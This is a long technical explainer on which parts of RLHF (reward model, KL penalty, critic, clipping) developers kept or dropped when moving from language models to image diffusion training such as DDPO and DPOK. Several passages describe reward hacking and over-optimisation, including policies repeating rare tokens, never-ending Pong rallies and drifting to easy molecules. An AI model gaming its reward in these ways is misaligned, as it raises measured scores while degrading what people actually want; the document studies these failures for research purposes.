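# What RLHF keeps and drops when it moves from text to images, video, audio and robots

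## The parts of RLHF for text and the job each one does

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning model on people's judgements of its output. It suits goals that people can recognise more easily than they can define, such as a helpful answer or a clean backflip. Early researchers applied it to simulated robots and video games, and it became widely known through ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in 2022. Developers have since used it to train models that generate images, video, speech and music, and models that control robots.

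RLHF for text has several parts, each with a separate job. Teams that applied it elsewhere often kept some parts and left out others, and whether they were right depends on what each part was for.

### The policy and the reward model

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, a rule that gives probabilities to possible next outputs. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the basic recipe into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between outputs and fit a reward model to those preferences. Finally, they sample outputs from the policy, score them with the reward model, and adjust the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

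Most reward models are based on the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the probability that a person prefers output A to output B is 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))), where r is the reward model's score. If A scores one point higher than B, people should choose A about 73% of the time. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

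RLHF uses a reward model because human labels are scarce. In an early language experiment, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), the policy produced two million texts during training, but people provided at most 60,000 labels, so the reward model supplied nearly every score. Those scores are only reliable for text that resembles what the labellers saw, and training can push the policy outside that range. Lambert gives the example of a policy that repeats rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model gives them high scores. This is called reward hacking, which means that the measured reward goes up while the quality it is meant to measure gets worse.

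### The KL penalty and the reference policy

The usual defence is to charge the policy for moving away from its starting point. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, called the reference policy and written π_ref. Training then looks for the policy π that does best on this objective:

maximise E[r(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is an output that the policy samples for some prompt, and E is the average over such samples. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(x)/π_ref(x)) over the same samples. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to outputs, and it grows when the policy favours outputs that were improbable under the reference policy. The coefficient β sets how strongly this divergence is penalised.

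This objective has an exact solution. Dividing it by β gives the average of r(x)/β − log(π(x)/π_ref(x)). Up to a constant, that is minus the KL divergence between π and a third distribution:

p*(x) = π_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. A KL divergence cannot fall below zero, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the best possible policy is p* itself, which is the reference policy with every probability multiplied by exp(r(x)/β) and then rescaled. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as an update of beliefs, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

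Changing β can change which of two outputs is more likely. For example, the reference policy gives one output a probability of 0.1 and another output for the same prompt 0.001, so the first is 100 times likelier. The second scores one point higher. At β = 0.5, the extra point multiplies the second output's odds relative to the first by exp(2), about 7.4, and the first is still about 13.5 times likelier. At β = 0.1, the multiplier is exp(10), about 22,000, which makes the second about 220 times likelier. The order flips at a β of roughly 0.22.

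A one-point difference in reward corresponds to a 73% preference. The low β has made an answer common that the reference policy rarely gave, which is an improvement if the reward model is right but spreads a rare mistake if the extra point is a scoring error.

Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. It also works as an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping outputs varied. Finally, it was part of the task, because their labellers judged only the style of a text and the penalty had to keep that text coherent and on topic. Without it, training against an automatic sentiment score produced gibberish, with words such as "easily" repeated several times in a row. Replacing the penalty with a plain entropy bonus also produced gibberish, so rewarding variety was not enough to keep the text coherent. A coding error later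 separated the effects of the reward and the penalty. It reversed the reward but kept the pull towards natural language, and the model wrote fluent text of exactly the kind labellers had been told to rate lowest.

Korbak and colleagues show that the penalty is needed even if the reward model's scores match human preferences exactly. Without it, the policy that maximises expected reward puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring output, or shares it among tied outputs. They call this distribution collapse. It is a separate failure from reward hacking, and a better reward model fixes only reward hacking.

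The penalty only partly protects variety, however. It averages over the policy's own samples, so outputs that the policy has stopped producing hardly affect it. Lambert calls this direction of the KL divergence "mode seeking", meaning that the policy can settle on one cluster of likely outputs and ignore others. Suppose a policy drops outputs that make up half of the reference policy's probability and keeps the rest in the same proportions. Its divergence is log 2, or about 0.69, so at β = 0.1 the penalty is about 0.07 points of reward, which is a weak deterrent.

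Direct preference optimisation (DPO) follows from the same formula for p*. Solved for the reward, the formula gives β · log(p*(x)/π_ref(x)) plus a constant that is the same for every output to one prompt. The constant cancels when two outputs face each other. Developers can therefore put the two models' probabilities straight into the Bradley-Terry formula and train on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs with this loss:

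−log σ( β · [ log(π(x_w)/π_ref(x_w)) − log(π(x_l)/π_ref(x_l)) ] )

where x_w is the preferred output, x_l the rejected one, and σ the function 1/(1 + exp(−z)). DPO needs no separate reward model, and in its basic form it learns from a fixed stock of pairs without fresh samples from the policy. The reference policy has not gone away. It sits inside the loss, and β still sets the strength of the tie.

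### Baselines and the critic

The objective defines what training should maximize, and the policy gradient is the basic tool for maximizing it. It raises the log-probability of each sampled output in proportion to its reward. If all rewards are positive, every sampled output gets pushed up, including the bad ones, and the useful signal lies only in the differences between pushes. Subtracting a baseline from the reward removes much of the noise this causes and leaves the advantage, which measures how much better the output did than expected. The average gradient stays the same as long as the baseline does not depend on the sampled output.

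Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm in the classic recipe, takes its baseline from a critic, a second network also called a value function. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) train the critic to predict the reward still to come from any intermediate state. In text RLHF the critic is usually another copy of the language model and makes a prediction at every token. The reward model scores only the finished answer, but the critic's predictions let PPO assign credit or blame to single tokens. If the prediction jumps after a token, that token gets a positive advantage. Using a critic means keeping one more large model in memory, and Lambert notes that researchers have not settled on a good way to train one from a language model.

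Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without the critic. It samples several answers to one prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's mean. If four answers get rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.22. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Every token in the best answer gets +1.34, including any token that made it worse. A similar method, REINFORCE leave-one-out, subtracts the mean reward of the other three answers from each answer's reward. This gives +0.40, +0.13, −0.13 and −0.40, which are smaller but in the same proportions.

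Because of this division, rewards of 0.63, 0.61, 0.59 and 0.57 produce exactly the same GRPO advantages as the first set, though the gaps are ten times smaller. If those small gaps are noise in the reward model, GRPO trains on them as strongly as it would on real differences in quality. The method also assumes that the policy can try the same prompt many times. That is easy with text but, as Lambert remarks, less natural for a robot, which would have to try several actions from the same state.

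### Clipping, and why it does not replace the KL penalty

PPO uses each batch of samples for several gradient steps. After the first step the policy no longer matches the version that produced the samples, which the literature writes as π_old. PPO therefore weights each advantage A by the ratio ρ = π(a)/π_old(a), where a is the sampled token or action, and then limits what a change in that ratio can earn:

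maximise E[ min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) ]

With ε = 0.2, raising a good action's probability by more than 20%, or lowering a bad action's by more than 20%, does not improve the objective further. Taking the minimum preserves the gradient when an update has moved an action's probability the wrong way, so later updates can correct it. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the effect as an approximation to a trust region, a zone around the old policy within which an update is considered safe.

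Schulman and colleagues measured the effect of clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Training with clipping at ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. Training with no clipping and no penalty averaged −0.39, worse than acting at random, because it went badly wrong on one task.

PPO limits how far the policy moves in each update, but not how far it drifts from its starting point over many updates. It resets π_old to the current policy after every batch, and the clipped objective doesn't include π_ref. An output whose probability rises by 20% per batch goes from 0.001 to more than 0.1 in 26 batches without any single update breaking the limit. The term "KL penalty" can be confusing here because Schulman and colleagues also used it for a penalty they tested on the distance from π_old. That penalty also limits only the size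 of each step, so a policy trained with it can drift just as far.

Clipping often has no effect. The ratio is exactly 1 in the first gradient step on a batch, and Lambert points out that teams training language models frequently take only that step, which leaves the KL penalty as the active restraint. Tülu 3 used four update iterations per batch for its smaller models and one for its largest. A team that takes one step per batch and also drops the KL penalty has neither restraint, even if its code still contains the clipping formula.

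### Where the parts came from

RLHF was developed in stages. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) supplied the reward model in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots or Atari games and asked which clip was better. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight robotics tasks without access to the true reward. With 900 comparisons, a one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips.

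Christiano and colleagues trained their policies from random weights, so there was no pretrained model worth staying near and no penalty for moving away from one. Reward hacking was still a danger, and they guarded against it by collecting new comparisons as the policy changed. When they instead collected all the comparisons at the start, the policy playing Pong, a table-tennis game, sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so its rallies never ended.

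The penalty for diverging from a frozen pretrained model came from separate work on music generation. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2017), which had circulated since 2016, trained a small network on melodies from 30,000 songs and then tuned it with hand-written rules of music theory. It used variants of Q-learning, an older family of algorithms, rather than PPO, but the objective was the one above: reward minus a penalty for divergence from a fixed copy of the original network. The share of notes in excessively repeated runs fell from 63% to almost nothing, and listeners preferred the tuned melodies. A comparison model trained on the rules alone lost what it had learned from real songs. Its notes became about as probable under the original network as random picks from the 38 available actions.

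A second experiment in the same paper shows that a KL penalty does little to discourage a shortcut the reference policy already takes often. The network wrote chemical formulas for drug-like molecules, and it could exploit the reward by writing a single nitrogen atom or a long chain of carbons. The team added rules against both, but the tuned model still drifted towards simple molecules rich in carbon, and its average score for drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417. Jaques and colleagues explain that simple strings score well on the other measures and that carbon was already common under the original network.

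Ziegler and colleagues then joined the two lines of work by training the language model GPT-2 with a reward model from human comparisons, PPO, and a KL penalty. The KL penalty had been used on music before it became standard for text. Runs with the same β but different random seeds ended at very different distances from the reference policy, so in some experiments the team set a target distance and let a controller adjust β. The controller raised β by up to 2% per update when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below. The targets were 6 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of divergence) for descriptive writing and 10 for cheerful writing. Most later systems for text keep β constant.

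### When leaving a part out is justified

Even for text, many developers later dropped the critic and then, for some kinds of training, the KL penalty. Omitting a part is principled if two conditions are met. First, the problem that the part solved must be absent in the new setting, or something else must solve it. Second, an ablation, an experiment that removes the part and holds the rest fixed, must measure what the part protected.

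The 2017 robotics and Atari work passes this test. Its policies had no pretrained skills to lose, and fresh comparisons kept the reward model valid. When an experiment removed those comparisons, the result was measured by the true reward, which the policy never saw in training.

| Part | Problem it solves | What an ablation has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Reward hacking, collapse of variety, loss of skills that the reward does not cover | Quality according to judges other than the reward model, and variety across samples |
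| Critic | Noisy gradients, and no credit for single steps | Speed and stability of learning for the same computing cost |
| Clipping | Destructive single updates | Stability when each batch serves several gradient steps |
| Fresh comparisons | A reward model that no longer fits the policy's outputs | Human judgement of outputs from late in training |

The second condition rules out a common kind of evidence, a higher training score. The KL penalty gives up some reward to keep the policy close to the reference policy, so removing it will normally raise the training score whether or not the outputs improve. In Ziegler and colleagues' runs, policies that moved further from the reference policy earned more reward but wrote less natural text.

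## Language models: the critic dropped first, then the KL penalty

The recipe for text kept changing while other fields copied it. Starting in 2024, many language model developers stopped using a critic. Starting in 2025, many also removed the KL penalty, mainly when training on problems with checkable answers. The reasons for both changes depend on facts about text that may not hold for images, sound or robots.

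### Why a pretrained model can do without a critic

PPO can require four large networks in memory at once: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the critic. The critic reduces noise in the gradient, but *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues that this noise is barely a problem for language models. It is worst when a policy starts from random weights and might do almost anything next, whereas a language model has already been through pretraining and fine-tuning. In the Llama model they examined, after the first token, about 60% of the probability was on the most likely next token and more than 90% was on the top 16, out of a vocabulary of 32,000.

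Ahmadian and colleagues also argue that an unfinished answer has no true reward, so a critic that makes a prediction at every token models something that isn't part of the task. They proposed treating the whole answer as a single action.

They tested the first argument by varying how far PPO relies on its critic, which a setting called λ controls. At λ = 0, a token's advantage is the change in the critic's prediction from just before the token to just after it, plus any reward for the token itself. At λ = 1, PPO adds up these changes to the end of the answer, and the intermediate predictions cancel:

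advantage of token t = (reward actually received from t onwards) − V(t)

Here V(t) is the critic's prediction just before token t. The critic now serves only as a baseline, and its errors no longer bias the gradient. Training reward rose with every increase in λ, up to λ = 1. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and switching it off slightly improved the reward.

The next step was to remove the critic. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, can use a running average of past rewards as its baseline. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples k answers to each prompt, and the baseline for each answer is the mean reward of the other k − 1. In both methods the reward is the reward model's score minus the KL penalty.

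The table gives win rates in percent against the datasets' reference answers, with GPT-4 as the judge. Pythia and Llama are the pretrained models.

| Method | Baseline | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Critic, with credit for each token | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | Learned, but only a baseline | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE | Running average of rewards | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
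| RLOO, k = 4 | Mean of the other three answers | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

Ahmadian and colleagues report REINFORCE's gain over PPO as 3.2% to 20.3%. That range is actually for the vanilla policy gradient, which still learns its baseline, and the win rates put the lower end at 2.8 points. Replacing the learned baseline with a running average, and treating the answer as one action, added only another 0.3 to 3 points. Most of the gain over PPO therefore came before the learned baseline was removed. The result still favours removing it, since a second large network that doesn't improve results wastes memory. RLOO gained a further 6 to 9 points by comparing several answers, which requires more sampling.

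A poorly tuned PPO run may explain part of the 20-point gap on the Llama model, since PPO's answers there averaged 16.5 tokens, against about 61 for RLOO. Ahmadian and colleagues also used GPT-4 rather than human judges, and they did not study over-optimisation of the reward model.

### GRPO and the cost of a second network

The Chinese company DeepSeek reached a similar method while training models to do mathematics. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to save the memory and computation that a critic requires. The paper also argued that a critic is hard to train because it has to be accurate at every token, while the reward usually arrives only at the last one. Comparing a group of answers to the same question suits a reward model better, since reward models learn from such comparisons.

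With 64 answers per question, GRPO raised accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH set. These figures compare the model before and after reinforcement learning, not GRPO with PPO.

When the reward is simply right or wrong, a group baseline gives every answer an advantage of zero if all the answers in the group are correct or all are wrong. The policy then learns nothing from that prompt, a weakness many later systems had to work around.

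Neither team dropped the KL penalty along with the critic. Ahmadian and colleagues used a β of 0.03 for summaries and 0.10 for dialogue, and called the penalty crucial for keeping text coherent. DeepSeek used 0.04 but moved the penalty out of the reward and into the loss, so that the group comparison would involve only the reward model's scores. For each token it computes

π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1

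which is never negative, and whose average over the policy's samples equals the KL divergence. DeepSeek kept both choices when it later aligned a general-purpose model with human preferences. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives an objective with no critic and with the KL term in place.

Some teams made the opposite choice. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an open reproduction of DeepSeek's later work on reasoning, kept PPO's critic and removed the KL penalty. Hu and colleagues agreed with Ahmadian and colleagues on λ. Training was fast and stable at λ = 1 but slow and unstable at 0.95. Both teams found it a mistake to substitute the critic's predictions for the real reward, and they differed only on whether a learned baseline is worth training. Hu and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question, so they could have used a group baseline instead. Their 32-billion-parameter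 model scored 48.1% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 47.0% for DeepSeek's model, trained with GRPO from the same starting model. The two runs also differed in data, reward and KL penalty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the critic's effect.

### Over-optimisation and the KL penalty

Doubts about the KL penalty predate GRPO. To measure reward hacking, a researcher needs to know true quality as well as the reward model's score, and collecting enough human labels for that is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then trained policies against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

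The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, this formula fitted the reinforcement learning runs:

gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy's size and training data. The score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and falls back to its starting value at e times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Larger proxies and more comparisons helped, and with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons a proxy barely beat chance.

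Gao and colleagues then varied the KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. Runs with different penalties followed the same curve of gold score against distance. A stronger penalty only made a run settle at an earlier point on the curve, so it affected the gold score much as stopping training early would. At any given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. The team therefore set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments. The paper introducing DDPO, an early reinforcement learning method for image generators, later drew on this finding.

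Early stopping can replace the KL penalty only if someone knows when to stop. Gao and colleagues could see the peak because they had the gold model, but ordinary training provides only the proxy's score, which does not show when to stop. They cautioned that their finding might be sensitive to the training settings. They also noted that PPO's limit on each update slows the policy's drift even without a penalty, and could not explain why this seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty did.

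The experiments used one kind of task, following written instructions, and the gold and proxy models were similar networks that may make the same mistakes. A real reward model can also fail because its labels don't reflect what people want, and experiments with a synthetic judge don't test for that. The gold model rates answers one at a time, so it cannot detect a policy that gives everyone the same good answer.

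These limits help to reconcile the finding with the gibberish that Ziegler and colleagues got without a KL penalty. Their automatic reward measured only sentiment, so only the penalty kept the text readable. The gold model had learned from human judgements of whole answers, so it was likely to score incoherent ones lower. The penalty matters less when the reward also covers coherence.

Overoptimization can still occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the same formula to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality. The formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length, which models are known to exploit, did not stop quality from declining.

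### Why reasoning training removed the penalty

In 2025 many developers began training reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the result, so this training needs no learned reward model. Lambert reports that many developers then removed the KL penalty because training runs had become longer, the rewards were less prone to over-optimisation, and the policy could explore further without the penalty. His examples include Magistral, Skywork OR-1, RAGEN and Open-Reasoner-Zero. He warns that published accounts may leave out techniques a team used, so we can't count exactly how many teams removed the penalty.

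A much-copied justification for dropping the KL penalty comes from Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. They wrote that RLHF aims to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from where it started, whereas a model learning long reasoning can move a long way, so the penalty is unnecessary. This explains why a penalty would get in the way, but the argument is incomplete because large drift can also be a symptom of reward hacking.

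The choice of reward also helps explain why the KL penalty could be dropped. DAPO's main reward is +1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise. The team had a language model rewrite the questions so that every answer was an integer, which a program can check with few mistakes. A rule like this is as accurate on strange text as on ordinary text, so the policy cannot drift out of the range where the reward is valid. Preventing that drift was Ziegler and colleagues' first reason for the penalty, and it no longer applies here.

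Their other reasons for the penalty, variety and coherence, are harder to dismiss. Yu and colleagues found in early runs that the answers within some groups became nearly identical. In response, they raised the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28, which lets a token with a probability of 0.01 rise to 0.0128 in one round of updates instead of 0.012. They also saw gibberish and repetition in very long answers, and changed how the loss weights long answers to discourage both. DAPO thus uses other mechanisms to maintain variety and coherence, as the penalty does in preference training, though this does not prove that dropping the penalty caused either problem.

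DAPO's headline results also don't test the removal of the KL penalty, because it was not one of the five changes measured. DAPO added those changes one after another to a plain GRPO baseline, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 30% to 50%. The last change, which discards groups where every answer is right or every answer is wrong, accounted for 8 of those 20 points.

Hu and colleagues tested the KL penalty by training three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, one without the penalty, one with it in the loss, and one with it in the reward. The version without it had the highest average score on three mathematics and science benchmarks, and the other two learned more slowly. The team compared benchmark scores because a penalty in the reward distorts training scores. In a separate test, a Llama model also did better without the KL penalty in the loss.

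With one policy update per batch, clipping never took effect either, so almost nothing in their run limited drift. Training still stayed stable, perhaps because each update averaged over 8,192 answers and the learning rate was low. The run also started from a pretrained model with no instruction tuning, so a KL penalty would have pulled the policy back towards behaviour there was little reason to keep.

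The larger model did not seem to lose broad knowledge. Its score rose from 83.3 to 84.9 on MMLU, a wide-ranging exam, and from 55.1 to 74.4 on the harder MMLU-Pro. Both exams test for correct answers, so they do not measure whether the model can write as well as before, or with as much variety.

Removing the KL penalty is optional even in reasoning training. Hu and colleagues list the prominent reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 among those trained with KL regularisation. A penalty seems to slow this kind of learning without preventing it.

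### How the omission spread

Later papers often dropped the KL penalty without repeating the argument for doing so. *UloRL* (2025), on training with very long outputs, follows DAPO in removing it and spends one sentence on the change. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) follows another earlier method and gives simplicity and memory as its reasons. *SmartSnap* (December 2025), on training agents, writes GRPO's objective without a KL term, although the original formula had one.

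Dropping the KL penalty removes the need for a reference policy, using a rule as the reward removes the reward model, and a group baseline replaces the critic. Together, these changes save memory by cutting PPO's four networks to one. But saving memory does not make it safe to drop the KL penalty. That was reasonable because the reward was a rule, and a team that copies the shortened formula into a project with a learned reward no longer meets that condition.

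Practice in preference training is more conservative. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, an October 2026 tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues, still presents reward minus a KL penalty as a foundation for several alignment methods. For checkable rewards, Hu and colleagues' ablation is direct evidence that removing the penalty can improve accuracy. For learned preference rewards, Gao and colleagues found that the penalty gave no benefit beyond that of stopping early, which doesn't show that a team can remove it and keep training.

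### Conditions for leaving each part out

Dropping the critic made sense in text because the policy started out strong, the reward came only at the end, and another attempt at the same prompt took little time or compute. The attempts also had to earn different rewards, since comparing equal ones gives no training signal. A critic may justify the memory it uses if the policy starts out weak, attempts take a lot of time or compute, or there is useful information about success partway through.

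Two arguments support dropping the KL penalty. In reasoning training, the reward stays accurate however far the policy moves, and developers want the policy to move. They still need to check for lost variety and for damage to skills that the reward doesn't measure. With a learned reward, the argument depends on stopping early. Choosing when to stop requires an independent measure of quality, such as human judgement of outputs from different points in the run, and variety needs a separate check. Neither argument applies to a long run with a learned reward and no independent measure of quality.

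## DDPO and DPOK: the first image systems, one without and one with a KL penalty

Two research teams brought the RLHF training loop to text-to-image models in May 2023, within days of each other. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimisation), which has no KL penalty. *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) kept the penalty. Both teams fine-tuned early versions of Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator, and built on a method that Ying Fan and Kangwook Lee had published a few months earlier for generating realistic images with a diffusion model in fewer steps.

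The models are long out of date, but later papers still cite the 2023 results as evidence about the KL penalty on images. Some of that evidence is weaker than the citations suggest.

### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

A diffusion model starts from random noise, written x_T, and removes the noise over T steps until it reaches a finished image, x_0. DDPO used 50 steps. At each step the network takes the current noisy image x_t and the prompt, and predicts a mean μ for the next, slightly cleaner image. The sampler then draws that image from a Gaussian distribution around the mean:

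π(x_{t−1} | x_t, prompt) = Normal( μ(x_t, t, prompt), σ_t² )

The spread σ_t is fixed in advance, so training changes only the mean.

A policy gradient needs the log-probability of the policy's output. This is simple to compute for text, because the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. It is harder for a finished image, whose probability is an integral over all the denoising paths that could end in that image. Earlier methods avoided the problem by training the model on its own images with extra weight on the high-scoring ones, which relies on an approximation to the image's probability.

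Both 2023 papers treat each denoising step as a separate decision instead:

- The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image x_t.
- The action is the next image, x_{t−1}.
- The policy is the Gaussian above.
- The reward is zero at every step except the last, where a reward model or program scores x_0.

The log-probability of each action can now be computed exactly and, up to a constant, is −‖x_{t−1} − μ‖² / (2σ_t²). Training works as REINFORCE does for text. If the finished image scores above the baseline, the update moves each of the 50 predicted means towards the sample the policy drew. Every step gets the same credit, and later image systems tried to refine this credit assignment.

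The method needs only the reward's value, so the reward can be something with no gradient, such as the size of a compressed file. Fan and colleagues considered passing gradients back through the whole denoising path but judged this would take too much memory and could be numerically unstable.

A denoising step therefore plays the role that a token plays in text, but two differences complicate the KL penalty. The tokens are themselves the answer, whereas a viewer sees only the finished image, not the denoising steps that produced it. Denoising also starts from random noise, which the policy doesn't choose but which strongly affects the image.

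### What DPOK's penalty measures

Fan and colleagues wanted to penalise the divergence between the two models' finished images, since only the images matter to a user. They couldn't compute it, because it depends on the same integral over paths. They penalised an upper bound instead:

KL(final images) ≤ Σ_t E[ KL( π(x_{t−1} | x_t) ‖ π_ref(x_{t−1} | x_t) ) ]

The proof starts from the fact that discarding information can never increase a KL divergence, so the divergence between final images is at most the divergence between whole paths. The path divergence is a sum over denoising steps, and the starting noise adds nothing to it because both models draw that noise from the same distribution.

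Each term is easy to compute because the KL divergence between two Gaussians with the same variance σ_t² is ‖μ − μ_ref‖² / (2σ_t²). The penalty is therefore a weighted squared distance between the two networks' predictions at the noisy images the policy itself produces.

In text, the sum over tokens equals the divergence between complete answers. In diffusion models, the sum over denoising steps also counts differences in the path each model takes to an image. A small penalty therefore guarantees that the images have stayed close to the reference model's, but the penalty can be large even if the distribution of images hasn't changed.

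The starting noise causes a second difference. The optimal policy for text multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(r/β). *Adjoint Matching* (2024) shows that adding a path penalty to a diffusion model does not produce that distribution, because the policy can improve how it denoises each starting noise but cannot make good starting noises more common.

For example, suppose there are two equally likely starting noises, and the reference model produces a good image 10% of the time from the first and 90% of the time from the second. Good images earn 1, bad ones earn 0, and β is 0.5, so the odds of a good image should rise by a factor of about 7.4. Applying this factor to all images together, as in text, raises the share of good images from 50% to 88%. Applying it to each starting noise separately raises the shares to 45% and 98.5%, which average 72%. The penalty is therefore stricter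 than it would be in text with the same β, and stricter for some starting noises than others.

If the sampler adds no noise after the start, the starting noise fully determines the image, and in theory this kind of fine-tuning has no effect. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) likewise states that the bias is largest when noise and image are tightly coupled. *Adjoint Matching* removes the bias by using a particular noise schedule during fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control* (2024) changes the distribution of the starting noise as well. Kevin Black and Sergey Levine, who co-wrote DDPO, also co-wrote this 2024 paper, and its objective includes the KL penalty over paths that DDPO left out.

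DPOK also simplifies the gradient of its penalty. The policy affects the penalty in two ways: through its prediction at each noisy image, and through which noisy images it reaches. DPOK's gradient includes the first effect and omits the second. The penalty therefore pulls each prediction towards the reference model's, but it doesn't discourage early steps from leading to noisy images where later predictions diverge. Fan and colleagues say that the full gradient is less efficient to compute and that the simpler one already worked well, but they don't report a comparison.

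### The green rabbit, and a critic in the appendix

In their main experiments, Fan and colleagues trained a separate model on each of four prompts, generating 20,000 images per prompt. The reward was ImageReward, a model trained on human assessments of images. They gave the reward a weight of 10 and the KL penalty a weight of 0.01, which corresponds to a β of 0.001.

DPOK tested the KL penalty on one of its four prompts, "A green colored rabbit". With the penalty, the policy scored well on both ImageReward and a predictor of aesthetic quality not used in training. Without it, the model could produce over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes. This is a proper ablation and supports keeping the penalty, but it covers only one prompt, with 50 images per model, and neither score would detect a policy that drew the same rabbit every time.

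The penalty had a different effect in supervised fine-tuning, where the model trained on 20,000 images from the original model, weighted by reward. It reduced over-saturation and raised the aesthetic score, but generally lowered ImageReward. Fan and colleagues tried two versions of the penalty. The first added a constant to every image's reward, which makes the weights more equal, but did little to improve visual quality even at high settings. The second penalised differences between the fine-tuned and original models' predictions, and lowered the reward a lot at high settings.

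DPOK attributes the contrast between reinforcement learning and supervised training to where each applies the penalty. Reinforcement learning applies it to fresh images from the policy, including kinds that the original model rarely made. Supervised training applies it only to a fixed set of images, so the penalty doesn't cover new kinds of images that the policy has started to make. The supervised version also reverses the direction of the KL divergence, averaging over the original model's images rather than the policy's, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences.

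A weak KL penalty still allows large changes. Given the prompt "Four roses", the original model tended to draw whiskey, because a whiskey brand has that name. After training, it drew flowers, and the ImageReward score rose from −0.52 to 1.12. A much stronger penalty would have preserved the mistake by keeping the model closer to the original.

DPOK also had a critic, described mostly in the appendix. It predicts the final reward from a noisy image, and training subtracts that prediction from the actual reward. The critic therefore serves only as a baseline, the role in which critics for text worked best. On the prompt "A dog on the moon", adding the critic raised ImageReward from 0.86 to 1.51 and the aesthetic score from 5.57 to 5.60. It also sped up learning on a set of 183 prompts.

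That is a large gain, but the experiment compares a learned baseline with what appears to be no baseline, since the basic DPOK objective multiplies the gradient by the raw reward. A simple average of past rewards might have produced much of the same improvement. The experiment shows that image training needs a baseline, but not whether a second network has to learn it.

When Fan and colleagues trained on many prompts at once, they used the critic and cut the KL penalty's weight to a tenth of its earlier value. They didn't repeat the ablation of the penalty in this setting. With 50,000 images, ImageReward scores rose from 0.22 to 0.55 on 104 prompts from one set and from 0.13 to 0.58 on the other set's 183 prompts. Aesthetic scores rose by 0.04 on both sets.

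### DDPO and stopping by hand

Black and colleagues had wider aims, training on up to 398 prompts at once and using four rewards. Two were based on file size, one favouring images that compress well and the other images that compress badly. A third was an aesthetic predictor fitted to 176,000 human ratings. For the fourth, the vision-language model LLaVA described each image, and a program measured how closely the description matched the prompt.

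Instead of using a critic, DDPO keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the rewards for each prompt. It normalizes rewards with them much as GRPO later did for text, but includes rewards from earlier batches as well as the current one. The statistics are kept separate because some prompts are harder than others. For example, the original model never succeeded at "a dolphin riding a bike", so even its best attempts would have scored below an average taken over all prompts.

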